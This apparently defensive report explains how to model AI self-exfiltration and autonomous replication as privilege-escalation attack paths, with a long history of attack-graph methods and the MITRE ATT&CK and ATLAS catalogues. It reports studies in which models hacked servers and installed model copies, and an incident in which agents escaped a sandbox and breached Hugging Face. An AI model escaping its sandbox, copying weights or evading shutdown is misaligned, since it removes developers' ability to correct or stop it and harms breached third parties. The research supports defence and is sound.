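# Modeling AI self-exfiltration and replication as privilege escalation attack paths

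## What are AI self-exfiltration and autonomous replication?

Self-exfiltration is when an AI model copies its own weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, to a place its developer does not control. Autonomous replication is a broader term for a model setting up working copies of itself without human help, whether or not it had to take the weights from anyone. Researchers study both as part of work on loss of control, where people can no longer correct an AI system or switch it off. The word "exfiltration" comes from computer security, where it means moving data out of a network without permission.

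Security teams commonly describe an intrusion as an attack path, a sequence of steps that each give the intruder the access needed for the next. A model copying itself out of its developer's data centre would seem to follow such a path, starting from the inside. Whether this description is accurate enough for planning defences and tests depends on exactly what the model does, and writers on the subject use the same few terms for rather different events.

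### Weights, agents and harnesses

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how companies release AI models, describes weights as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour. They are stored as large files. The files for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, total about 119 gigabytes. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model.

Before a model can produce text, inference software has to load its weights onto specialised processors (GPUs). A separate program then has to turn that text into actions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) gives an early but still useful description of this program, which it calls scaffolding and most people now call a harness. The harness runs the model in a loop, and a model run this way is called an agent. The harness first sends the model a goal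 and a list of available actions. The model writes out some reasoning and then names an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The harness carries out the action on a virtual machine, adds the result to the text the model will see next, and prompts the model again.

The parts of an agent can be on different computers. In the online discussion *but have the weights left the server*, a commenter quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who expects developers to divide the work among at least three logically separate machines: an inference server that runs the model, a second server that runs the agent loop, and an execution server that runs the agent's code. An agent that takes over "its" machine has therefore usually taken over the execution server, while the weights are on another machine.

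*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an agent as having replicated itself only when it has deployed its weights, application code and runtime environment on other machines without human supervision. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) use a similar list, made up of the weights, the harness and the prompt that tells the new copy what to do.

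### Four events that all get called escape

The simplest case is a model copying its own weights. Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade instructed several Qwen models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install themselves on it. Three of the models succeeded, and each successful run left a second instance of the same model answering requests on that server. The term "exfiltration" fits these runs only loosely, because the weights were already public and so outside the developer's control.

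A model can also copy another model's weights. The same team ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 through the exercise, but customers reach those models only through an online service, and the agents had no access to their weights. The researchers therefore put Qwen weights on the starting machine, and Claude and GPT copied those, so a successful run produces a new Qwen agent. The result is good evidence that a model can break into a machine and install a model there, but it is no evidence that Claude could obtain its own weights.

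An agent can also escape its sandbox (the isolated virtual computer in which a developer lets it run code) without taking any weights. The model can keep running on the developer's inference servers, sending commands out through the security gap its agents have made, and it stops when the developer stops serving it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox during a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the losses as credentials, private data and administrator access. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* described the models as "loose on the internet" for several days. A reader could easily take that to mean that copies were running on strangers' computers, which this kind of escape doesn't require.

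The discussion in *but have the weights left the server* centered on this confusion. It opened with a demand that OpenAI show that no copy had escaped. Several people replied that nothing suggested one had, since developers guard the servers that hold the weights much more closely than the ones that run test code. That is a fair reason to think copying unlikely, but it relies on how such companies usually arrange their machines, and the agents in this incident had also gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. It was therefore reasonable to ask for evidence, even if there was little reason to suspect that a copy had escaped.

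In the remaining case, a person deliberately releases an agent built to copy itself. Air and colleagues call this an AI worm, after the self-spreading programs that have troubled networks for decades, and treat it as a separate threat from an agent acting on its own initiative. The person supplies the motive and can choose a model whose weights are free to download.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The definition doesn't specify where the agents run, so it would cover both an exfiltrated copy on a rented server and a group of agents running unnoticed inside the developer's own data centre, without any weights leaving it.

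### Closed and open weights

With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights, and customers send text in and receive text back. The model cannot run elsewhere until somebody, or the model itself, takes the weights or finds a way to recreate them. Air and colleagues list this as a barrier that a rogue frontier system would face and a human releasing a worm would not. Their second barrier is that the largest models may need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware than an ordinary server offers.

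In a post excerpted in *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike suggests, as a rule of thumb for the near future, that a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's servers. Once the model runs on someone else's servers, the developer can contact their administrator, who may not respond. Leike also thinks the loss of control is probably permanent, because copies and backups are so easy to make that nobody could find them all.

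Developers of open-weight models give up control of the weights on the day of release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes, in discussing misuse, that once weights are public the risks spread irreversibly, and that the safeguards trained into the model are relatively easy to remove. Public release also removes the hardest step in replication, which is obtaining the weights. In a minority of the successful runs that Air and colleagues report, the agent noticed that the model was publicly available and downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was on, although nobody had suggested this.

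A threat model for a closed-weight system has to begin with the developer's security, while one for an open-weight system can assume the weights are available and cover only where they will run. A closed model that could not reach its own weights might still set up an open one to work in its place, and Air and colleagues mention this kind of substitution as one way the barriers could fall.

### Being able and being inclined

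A model's capability to replicate if it tries is distinct from its propensity to try, and we can infer little about one from evidence about the other. Kinniment and colleagues measured only capability. Their agents sometimes refused a task as unethical, and a human overseer then replaced the refusal with a sentence of agreement and let the run continue. In one long run on a phishing exercise, the overseer did this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. The scores therefore don't show what the agents would have done if left alone.

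A model's ability to replicate can far exceed its tendency to try. According to Air and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a rise in replication capability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but reported no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations. Leike argues that once a model is able to leave its developer's control, whether it stays depends on its alignment, meaning whether training has given it aims that match the developer's.

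In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues add that a capable and badly inclined system also needs a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. They describe that environment partly in terms of access (the channels through which the system can affect the world) and permissions (what it is authorized to do). An agent with access to cloud infrastructure, for example, has opportunities to replicate that a customer-service chatbot lacks. METR similarly sorts the evidence in its 2026 assessment into means, motive and opportunity. Attack paths describe opportunity and the skill needed to use it. They assume a motive, which is more reasonable for a human attacker than for a model whose motives are uncertain.

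### From "replication and adaptation" to "rogue replication"

The first systematic attempt to measure any of this came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and that went by the name ARC Evals when the work began. In the 2023 paper Kinniment and colleagues coined the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, for a cluster of four abilities. A system has ARA to the extent that it can, on its own,

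- make money, for instance by freelance work or by cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

"Adaptation" mostly refers to the last of these, together with the self-improvement in the third. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that replication and adaptation matter in combination because copies that vary in how well they earn money or avoid detection will undergo selection, and the better ones will displace the rest. A system that could only duplicate itself would be much easier to deal with.

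The authors deliberately left escape off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk after a leak or theft, when the system might have ready access to its weights and malicious people might have trained it further. If a model fell below the threshold, its developer could argue that even a stolen copy would not sustain itself. The authors thought the harm would be much harder to bound once a model passed the threshold, because one would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over years of running. The agents of 2023 were far below the threshold and completed only the easiest of twelve trial tasks.

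Other organisations adopted the idea and changed it. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Anthropic's version put more weight on offensive skills, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities and deceiving people, alongside the system's ability to gather resources and keep itself running for as long as no human intervenes. This brought the concept closer to what a security team would recognise as an intrusion. Anthropic also made autonomous replication one of the triggers for a stricter tier of safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Air and colleagues report that the 2024 version of the policy demoted it to a checkpoint that did not by itself require the stricter tier, and that the 2026 version removed it from that tier's thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release.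 Meanwhile, tests have shown AI systems to be more capable of autonomous replication.

In November 2024, METR published a threat model called "rogue replication". According to Air and colleagues, it treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. It focuses on a population of agents and what sustains it, whereas the 2023 paper focused on what a single system could do.

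More recent threat models set out the order of events. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which considers how outsiders might detect a loss of control from public information, an agent first escapes its developer's control through self-exfiltration, theft of the model or scheming. It then accumulates computing power, labour, money, energy and physical infrastructure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) starts with one or a few agents that an organisation has deployed for some task. The agents gain the ability to copy themselves, secure computing power and avoid shutdown, and the resulting population outlives the task. The organisation may believe it has decommissioned the agents, but their actions remain attributable to it even though nobody oversees them any longer.

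### Privilege, and how far the comparison goes

In computer security, a privilege is a right to read, change or run something on a system. Privilege escalation means gaining rights beyond those one was given. Suppose Anna joins an accounts department and receives a login that opens only the invoice folder. In the folder she finds a colleague's note containing the password for the department's administrator account, which can reset other people's passwords. She resets the payroll manager's password, signs in as the manager, and can now change salaries. Nobody gave her that right, and no single mistake was enough to give it to her. Each thing she obtained was useful mainly because it gave her access to the next.

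Self-exfiltration follows the pattern of privilege escalation until a copy runs elsewhere. The agent starts with a narrow set of rights, typically to run code in a sandbox. For a closed model to run on an outside machine, something would have to read the weight files, send a very large amount of data out of the developer's network, and start programs on a computer with suitable processors. Each step requires a right that the developer or a third party holds and has not granted to the agent. A defender can therefore check who has each right and what else it leads to. An attack graph, a formal model of all the known attack paths through a system, shows this for a whole network at once.

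Even here, some steps depend on privilege escalation but are not escalation themselves. Air and colleagues score each run against eight milestones in a fixed order. The first four end with full control of the target machine. The other four (finding the weights, copying them, starting the model, and getting an answer from it) mostly use rights the agent has already gained, and a run can fail at them because of installation errors even when the agent has all the access it needs.

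Privilege escalation is a poorer description of an agent that pays for its own computers. If an agent earns money through freelance programming and rents a server, it bypasses no access control, because the provider grants access in exchange for payment. The distinction is less clear when a cloud company checks a customer's identity. Getting through such a check by deceit is close to using the payroll manager's login, though Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that models could not yet reliably pass these checks. An agent that steals its computing power is escalating privileges, since it has to break into each new machine.

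Continued operation fits the attack-path model worst. Anna only has to reach the payroll system once, whereas a population of agents has to keep paying its bills and replacing lost machines indefinitely, while people notice and respond. In *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration*, Leike guesses that an escaped model would probably fail to keep up with newer ones and might settle into an economic niche, quite possibly criminal, that covered its cloud computing costs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* classes rogue replication as a failure of lifecycle management, which means knowing which agents are running and retiring them when their work is done. It attributes the difficulty to the lack of any party able to enforce a shutdown everywhere copies might be. Such a shutdown would involve hosting companies, payment firms and courts, none of which appear on a map of access rights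 inside the developer's network.

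## How does an attack graph represent privilege escalation?

An attack graph consists of nodes connected by arrows. In most versions, each node represents what an intruder has gained so far, and each arrow represents an action that gains something more. Privilege escalation then appears as a chain of arrows from a starting node to a goal.

*A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics Using Attack Graphs* (Abraham and Nair, 2015) traces such diagrams back to the US Department of Defense in the late 1980s, when analysts drew them by hand. Red teams, which attack an organisation at its request to test it, were still doing so in 2002. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) describes gigantic diagrams on floor-to-ceiling whiteboards and puts the practical limit at about a hundred nodes. *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (Sheyner and Wing)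 reproduces one drawn by a red team at Sandia, an American national laboratory.

Between 1994 and 2006, researchers went from drawing attack graphs to computing them. Much of the progress came from changing what each node represents, because that choice determines how large the graph grows and which questions it can be used to answer.

### Graphs of who can act as whom

The earliest of these models, Dacier and Deswarte's *Privilege Graph* (1994), deals only with permissions. It starts from a table with a row for every user and a column for every file, where each cell lists what the user may do with the file. Rules let users pass rights on, so the table changes. The "safety problem" is whether following these rules can ever lead to a table in which somebody holds a right they should not have. Earlier work had shown that no procedure can answer this for every possible set of rules. Simpler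 models allowed a quick answer, but in the best known of them a user could hand over either all of their rights or none, which is too crude for most offices.

Dacier and Deswarte concentrated on a common case in between, where one person in effect gives another a whole set of rights. In one of their examples, a novice who finds his screen hard to configure points his account at an expert colleague's settings file. The computer then runs the expert's file with the novice's rights, so the expert could use it to do nearly anything the novice can do.

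Each node of a privilege graph is a set of privileges. An arrow from set N₁ to set N₂ means that anyone who can acquire N₁ can also acquire N₂. To solve the safety problem, an analyst starts from the privileges a user holds and looks for a path to any set that contains the forbidden right. Anna, the new accounts employee, could reach the payroll manager's rights by following two arrows, the first to the administrator account and the second from there to the payroll manager's rights.

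None of these arrows requires a software flaw. Each can be a permission that somebody granted deliberately, for a sensible reason, without seeing what the permissions would allow in combination. Dacier and Deswarte built a prototype that read the file permissions on a Unix system and produced the graph automatically. They also suggested giving each arrow a weight, so that a password found in a dictionary would count as an easier step than a well-chosen one. Present-day identity graphs map permissions across a whole organisation in the same way, showing which accounts can administer, reset or log in as others.

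### Adding software flaws and the network

Four years later, *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Swiler and Phillips, 1998) added software flaws and the connections between machines. The scanning tools of the time gave an administrator a checklist of weaknesses on each machine but did not show how an intruder might combine them. In the paper's graph, each node represents a stage of an attack, defined by the machines the intruder has reached, the level of access on them, and any changes made so far. Each arrow represents a single action by the intruder or by an unwitting helper, such as an employee who opens an attachment.

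A program builds the graph from three inputs. Attack templates describe known actions in general terms and the conditions each one requires. A configuration file describes the actual network, and an attacker profile lists the attacker's assumed skills and equipment. The program can start at the goal and work backwards. It finds every template that leads to the goal, fills in the real machines and users that meet the template's conditions, and treats the starting points of those actions as new goals. It stops when it reaches something the attacker already has.

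One network can have many attack graphs because each graph depends on the attacker profile. Swiler and Phillips imagine a business owner who accepts a fairly high chance of a break-in by a national-scale effort but only a small chance of one by an average attacker. The method can also find unrecorded attacks, since a path may combine parts of several known ones. However, Swiler and Phillips acknowledged that they had not yet generated a graph of realistic size.

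### States, actions and a goal

Sheyner and colleagues gave the stricter definition that much later work uses, in a 2002 paper that Longstaff and Wing reprint in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004). They define an attack graph as a tuple (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ), where

- S is a set of states, each a complete description of the network at one moment, including the access the intruder has on every machine;
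- τ is a set of transitions, the pairs of states in which one action leads from the first to the second;
- S₀ is the set of starting states;
- Sₛ is the set of success states, in which the intruder has reached the goal.

An attack is a path from a starting state to a success state. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the intruder can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. One action makes another possible when its effects include something in the other's preconditions.

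Suppose an office keeps its salary records on a payroll server, and an intruder already has an ordinary staff account. The intruder can try to use the staff account to gain a helpdesk account, then use the helpdesk account to take control of the server. The intruder can also try to take control of the server directly from the staff account. The example has three relevant facts (holding the staff account, holding the helpdesk account, controlling the server) and three actions.

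The office has one starting state, in which the intruder has only the staff account. Gaining the helpdesk account leads to a second state, and controlling the server leads to a success state. An intruder who has gained the helpdesk account can still use the direct action, so the graph needs two success states for controlling the server, one with the helpdesk account and one without it. The direct action also appears twice, as an arrow out of the starting state and another out of the second state, though this duplication is harmless in an office this small.

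Sheyner and colleagues used model checking to find every path. Engineers had developed the technique to find faults in circuits and communication protocols. A model checker takes a description of a system and a property that should always hold, and explores the states the system can reach. Here the property is that the network never enters an unsafe state, written AG(¬unsafe). If the property fails, an ordinary model checker prints one counterexample, which in this case is a sequence of attack steps that ends in an unsafe state.

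A single attack is of limited use to a defender who wants to stop them all, so Sheyner and colleagues modified the model checker to return every attack. The modified checker finds the states the intruder can reach from the start, then keeps only those from which an unsafe state is still reachable, along with the transitions between them. They prove that the resulting graph is exhaustive, meaning that it contains every attack possible in the model, and succinct, meaning that every state and transition in it belongs to at least one attack. Both proofs apply only to the model, so if the network description omits a machine, the graph omits every attack through it.

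A model of the network with two target machines had 91 yes-or-no variables, and so 2⁹¹ conceivable states. The intruder could reach only 101 of them, and the tool finished in about five seconds. Adding two machines, four kinds of action and some weaknesses raised the number of variables to 229. The resulting graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 arrows and took two hours to generate. Model checking took only five minutes of that, and assembling the graph took the rest.

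### Why it helps to assume that intruders never lose ground

Building a graph in which each node describes the entire network takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible descriptions doubles with every fact added. In 2002, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik argued in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* that analysts do not need all this detail. They assumed monotonicity, meaning that an intruder never loses access already gained and no action invalidates the preconditions of another.

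If a network is described by 20 true-or-false facts, a state graph could need up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 nodes, one for each combination. Under monotonicity, a fact that becomes true stays true, so the order in which an intruder gains things doesn't affect what they can eventually gain. The analyst only has to record whether each fact can ever become true and which actions would make it true, which takes 20 nodes.

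The calculation begins by marking the facts that are true at the start. Each round finds every action whose preconditions are all marked, then marks its effects. The process stops when a round adds nothing new. Every round but the last marks at least one more fact, so a network with 20 facts needs at most about 20 rounds. In the payroll office, the first round marks both the helpdesk account and control of the server, and the second finds the other way to control the server. For the larger network in the model-checking work, Ammann and colleagues calculated that they would need at most 229 nodes, one per variable, instead of 5,948.

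The monotonicity assumption isn't strictly true, because some actions crash the service they exploit and others use up a connection that a later action needs. Ammann and colleagues argue that treating these actions as monotonic does little harm, since an intruder with full control of a machine can usually restart the service, and a clever one can often use a single connection for two purposes. Their laboratory had spent more than a year encoding attacks from courses for penetration testers (people paid to break into systems) and had found none that fit the assumption worse than these, though they add that this experience is no guarantee.

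Defenders are a bigger problem for the monotonicity assumption than intruders are. Ammann and colleagues state that they do not model an intruder who gets caught and loses access. Their preconditions also cannot contain the word "not", so they cannot represent an action that works only while no alarm has sounded. The model of Sheyner and colleagues did include an alarm, but this made the graph much larger. A monotonic graph therefore describes what an intruder could reach if nobody responded. That is a reasonable worst case for a break-in that takes minutes, but a poor description of one in which staff revoke passwords while the intruder is still active. The incidents of 2026 give some chance to check this.

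### Graphs of reasons

*A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) rebuilt the idea of one node per fact in formal logic. Ou and colleagues had tried the model-checking tool on a network of 10 machines with five weaknesses each, and it took about 15 minutes and produced 10 million arrows. They also quote *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005), which concluded that no system had analysed a network of more than 20 machines.

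The new version, a logical attack graph, has two kinds of node. Each fact node holds a single statement, either a primitive fact taken directly from the network's configuration, such as which machine can contact which, or a derived fact about what the intruder can do. Each derivation node represents one application of a general rule, such as "if the intruder can contact a service, and the service has a weakness of this type, the intruder can run programs on the machine running it". Formally, the graph is a tuple (Nᵣ, Nₚ, N_d, E, L, G) of the derivation nodes, the primitive facts, the derived facts, the arrows, the labels, and the goal, which is one of the derived facts.

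A derivation node works as an "and" because all its conditions must hold, while a derived fact works as an "or" because any one derivation makes it true. In the payroll office, "the intruder controls the server" is an "or" with two derivations. One might require that the intruder holds the helpdesk account, that the office network lets the helpdesk contact the server, and that the server accepts the helpdesk's instructions. If the office removes any of these conditions, that derivation fails.

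Ou and colleagues say that the earlier graphs show how an attack can happen, while theirs show why. Their kind is often more convenient for a defender, because the bottom of the graph consists of settings that somebody can change. In their example, an intruder can alter files on a file server in two ways, both of which require first gaining access to a web server. The graph includes the web server step once and links both branches to it.

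This graph grows much more slowly. Under the most demanding rule in the set, an intruder who controls one machine can contact any other machine that it can contact. The rule applies to pairs of machines, so for N machines the number of derivations grows in proportion to N². Ou and colleagues generated graphs for fully connected networks of 1,000 simulated machines on a desktop computer with one gigabyte of memory, although the largest graph used nearly all of it.

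A compact graph can still contain an enormous number of paths. An earlier version of the same tool listed attack paths one at a time, and a real network of 20 machines overwhelmed it. Facts can also appear to justify each other in a circle. For example, full control of a machine lets an intruder alter its files, and altering the right files may give full control. An analyst has to ignore arrows that contribute only to such circles, and Ou and colleagues left the program for removing those arrows to future work.

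### Chances, cut sets and shared steps

So far the payroll graph shows only that the intruder can reach the server. Suppose an attempt to gain the helpdesk account succeeds with probability 0.8, the next step to the server with probability 0.5, and the direct attempt with probability 0.2. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so the outcome of one does not change the chances of the others.

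The two-step route has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 chance of working, and the direct route has a 0.2 chance. If an intruder tries both, the chance that both fail is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the chance of reaching the server is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. The office can lower that chance to 0.2 by blocking the two-step route, or to 0.4 by blocking the direct route instead.

On a large network, nobody can multiply out the chances for every path. Swiler and Phillips look for the most likely paths by replacing each chance with the negative of its logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition and makes the most likely path the shortest one. The two-step route's length is about 0.22 + 0.69 = 0.92, and the direct route's is about 1.61. Standard route-finding algorithms can then find the shortest path. Because the chances are estimates, Swiler and Phillips advise computing all the paths that are nearly as short as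 the best and looking for arrows that many of them share.

To bring the chance to zero, the office has to break every route. A set of actions that includes at least one from each route is a cut set, which Jha and colleagues call a critical set. In the payroll office, it is enough to block the direct step and either the helpdesk step or the second step. Blocking only the two steps of the longer route would leave the direct route open.

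In a changed version of the office, the direct route no longer exists and both routes begin with the helpdesk account. From there, one action succeeds with a chance of 0.5, as before, and a different action succeeds with a chance of 0.25. Each route has the same chance of success as it did before, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for one and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 for the other. But the routes now tend to fail together, because an intruder who cannot get the helpdesk account has no route left. The overall chance of success is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.5, which the earlier formula would overstate as 0.52.

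| What the office blocks | Chance if the routes are separate | Chance if the routes share the helpdesk step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| The helpdesk step | 0.20 | 0 |
| The second step of the 0.4 route | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The last step of the 0.2 route | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The overall chance barely changes, but the defence changes considerably because a single action is now a cut set. The gap between the two formulas widens as the shared step becomes harder. If the helpdesk step had a 0.4 chance of success and the next step on the better route were certain to work, the other route would add nothing, and the overall chance would be 0.4.

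An analyst can test whether a set of fixes is enough by deleting every arrow the fixes would prevent and checking whether the goal is still reachable, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Finding the smallest sufficient set is much harder. Standard methods would find it quickly if every fix removed just one arrow, but in practice a single fix, such as updating a program, removes arrows all over the graph. This makes the problem NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Jha and colleagues offer an approximation that repeatedly removes the action that appears in the most remaining attacks, and they prove a limit on how far its answer can be from the best one.

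### What the probabilities assume

The figure of 0.52 is correct only if the intruder will try both routes and a failed first attempt has no consequences. If a single failure were enough to get the intruder caught, the best choice would be the two-step route alone, which has a 0.4 chance of success. Sheyner and colleagues handle this by treating the graph as a decision problem. They assume the intruder always picks the action with the best chance of leading to success, and they calculate the chance of success under that policy.

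Independence is also a strong assumption. Swiler and Phillips note that an intruder's chances of gaining two people's accounts are closely related, because whatever works on one probably works on the other. They recommend treating the two as a single step. This problem could well be worse for an AI agent. Copies of one model have the same strengths and weaknesses, so attempts by ten copies may be closer to one attempt than to ten independent ones.

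Swiler and Phillips suggest getting the numbers for an attack graph from experts, records of past incidents, and experiments. They simply estimated the chance that a person opens and runs an email attachment at 0.9. In the work that Longstaff and Wing reprint, the researchers say they chose their detection rates arbitrarily. Such numbers can be good enough for comparing two defences on the same network, where an error affects both, even if they aren't good enough for estimating how likely a break-in is.

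The chance that an attacker can exploit a weakness also changes over time. Abraham and Nair compare two weaknesses in the same software, which score 10.0 and 8.6 on a standard scale of how easy a weakness is to exploit. After adjustment, the first score fell to 8.5 because no working attack code existed, while the second stayed at 8.6 because code was widely available. The first weakness would rank higher again once somebody published code for it.

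Abraham and Nair then turn these scores into probabilities by dividing the score of each available action by the total for all the actions available at that point, so the results always add up to one. Each probability is the chance that an intruder who moves on will take a particular arrow, not the chance that the attempt succeeds. In their model, the intruder always reaches the goal eventually. Such a model is useful for estimating how many steps an attack will probably take or which machines it will pass through, but reading its probabilities as chances of success, perhaps to support a safety decision, will give the wrong answer.

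### Uses, and the cost of generating the graphs

Jha and colleagues describe three uses for attack graphs. Before an attack, a security team can use the graph to compare possible fixes or decide where to put sensors. During an attack, software can match alarms to arrows in the graph, and several alarms along the same path are much better evidence of an intrusion than the same number scattered at random. Afterwards, investigators can use the graph to reconstruct what the intruder probably did.

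The method is most useful for deciding where to place a sensor. In the example that Longstaff and Wing reprint, the intruder had a 0.2 probability of reaching the goal undetected. Adding a sensor on the target machine reduced this to 0.16, while adding one on the connection between the two internal machines reduced it to 0.025. The detection rates were invented, but the large difference comes mostly from the network's layout, in which the original sensor watched only traffic from outside. An administrator who examined only the target machine could not have seen this difference.

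The computing resources required used to be the main reason for not doing this on real networks. *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters* (Li and Hale, 2025) returned to the older, more detailed type of graph, in which every node holds a complete network state, and generated it on a university computing cluster. The test network had 150 computers, a fifth of which had a weakness. The graph had 5,859,375 states and 56,640,625 arrows and took up 13.5 gigabytes.

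Two machines in the cluster, each running 40 parallel threads, finished in about 137 seconds. Exploring the states took 66 seconds, and sending the partial graphs to one machine and merging them without duplicates took 69. In a further experiment, Li and Hale found that using three or four machines made the whole job slower, because the extra machines did little to speed up the exploration and added to the merging work. They argue for using a cluster largely because a graph of this size can easily exceed an ordinary computer's memory.

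The result is still a large advance on 2002, when a two-hour run produced fewer than 6,000 states. But a network of 150 computers is small compared with a large company's or an AI developer's, and for networks of that size the compact graphs remain the realistic choice. Compact graphs depend on the monotonicity assumption, so they cannot represent defenders who respond to an attack.

### What the analyst has to supply

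Every version of the method needs an inventory of the machines, programs and accounts on the network, including which can contact which. It also needs a list of each machine's weaknesses, correct rules for what each action requires and achieves, a starting point, and usually a goal. Scanning software can collect much of the inventory and many of the known weaknesses. Swiler and Phillips thought that maintaining the configuration file by hand would be so tedious and error-prone that it could seriously limit the system's usefulness. They also warned that the finished file, together with the templates, would be valuable to an intruder.

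An error in the rules is harder to notice than a gap in the inventory. If a rule requires a condition that the action does not need, the graph will omit real attacks and the network will look safer than it is. If a rule leaves out a condition, the graph will fill with attacks that would never work. Longstaff and Wing reprint the hope that such tools might discover unexpected attacks. The tools can find new combinations of known actions, but they cannot find an attack that depends on an action nobody has written a rule for. Swiler and Phillips acknowledge this limit, writing that an assessment is only as complete as its database of attacks allows.

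An attack graph with an AI agent as the intruder would need the same inputs. The developer knows its own machines and permissions best, so the inventory should be easier to produce than the other inputs. The attacker profile would have to come from tests of what the model can do, and the templates from a reasonably complete list of actions a model might take.

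## What do catalogues of attacker techniques say about a rogue AI model?

Security teams keep lists of the actions that human attackers take, and such a list could supply much of what an attack graph needs. The best known is ATT&CK, a free public catalogue from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as based on real-world observations. MITRE and others have extended the approach to AI, first to cover attacks on AI systems and more recently AI systems that act as the attacker.

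### How ATT&CK is organised

ATT&CK sorts what attackers do into tactics, techniques and procedures. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, a technique is a general way to achieve it, and a procedure is how a particular attacker did so. Privilege escalation is one of the tactics. When Anna, the accounts employee in the earlier example, signed in with the payroll manager's password, she used a technique that ATT&CK calls "Valid Accounts". It appears under several tactics because a working login can get an attacker into a network, keep them there or give them more rights. ATT&CK divides many techniques into sub-techniques, and it divides this one by type of account.

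The current version came out on 13 October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Its largest part covers company networks and has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Two smaller parts cover mobile phones and industrial control systems.

Much of the catalogue's value comes from the evidence behind these entries. The company part also describes 178 groups of attackers, 842 pieces of software and 57 campaigns, and links them to techniques. A bank can look up the groups that have attacked other banks, see which techniques they favour, and check whether it would detect them. Teams also use the catalogue to plan exercises that imitate one group's habits. There are only 44 mitigations, because most, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, work against many techniques.

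The October release added techniques that involve AI, along with a campaign in which human attackers used AI to help break into Mexican government systems.

MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year, and its Center for Threat-Informed Defense warns that tools built on one version soon go out of date (MITRE CTID, 2025). Even the tactics can change. Version 19, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, splits "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth", which means hiding from a security system, and "Defense Impairment", which means damaging it. Anyone comparing another catalogue with ATT&CK therefore has to check which version of ATT&CK that catalogue's author used.

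### Why a catalogue is not a graph

Unlike an attack graph, which describes one network, ATT&CK describes attackers in general. If the payroll office stopped its server from accepting the helpdesk's instructions, its attack graph would lose the arrow from the helpdesk account to the server, but the ATT&CK entries for the same actions wouldn't change. ATT&CK's tactics run roughly in the order of an attack, from reconnaissance to damage, but a technique under one tactic doesn't necessarily make any technique under the next one possible.

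This matters when defenders measure their progress. They often mark every technique their organisation can block or detect, and treat the marked share as its coverage. In the payroll office, blocking both steps of the longer route would cover two of the three actions but leave the direct route open. Where both routes start with the helpdesk account, blocking that step would cover only one action in three but stop the intruder. Coverage is a reasonable guide for an organisation that doesn't know its network well, but ranking defences by coverage can put the less effective one first.

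To add a technique to a graph, somebody has to write an attack template for it, like those of Swiler and Phillips, and match the template to a particular network. The same technique might add hundreds of arrows to a large company's graph and none to a small company's.

Some of MITRE's tools look like attack graphs but have a different purpose. Analysts use Attack Flow to draw the sequence of techniques in an attack, usually showing the path one attacker took but not the other paths that were open. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a "Knowledge Graph" for ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. People can use it to explore and query the catalogue's entries, but it doesn't map anyone's network.

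### ATLAS and attacks on AI systems

ATLAS applies ATT&CK's format to AI. MITRE (2023) based it on real attacks and realistic red-team demonstrations, and intended it to complement ATT&CK. In ATLAS, the AI system is mainly the target. In one early case study, losses exceeded $77 million after an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system.

The catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025. By August 2026 there were 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, according to *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security company Expel. MITRE now releases updates every month.

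Many of the additions concern AI agents, but the adversary is usually an outsider who manipulates the agent, for example by planting false information in its memory. Only some of these entries would still apply if the agent itself were the adversary. ATLAS includes a technique that outsiders use to discover which tools an agent has, but a rogue model would not need it because its harness provides the list of tools at the start of a run.

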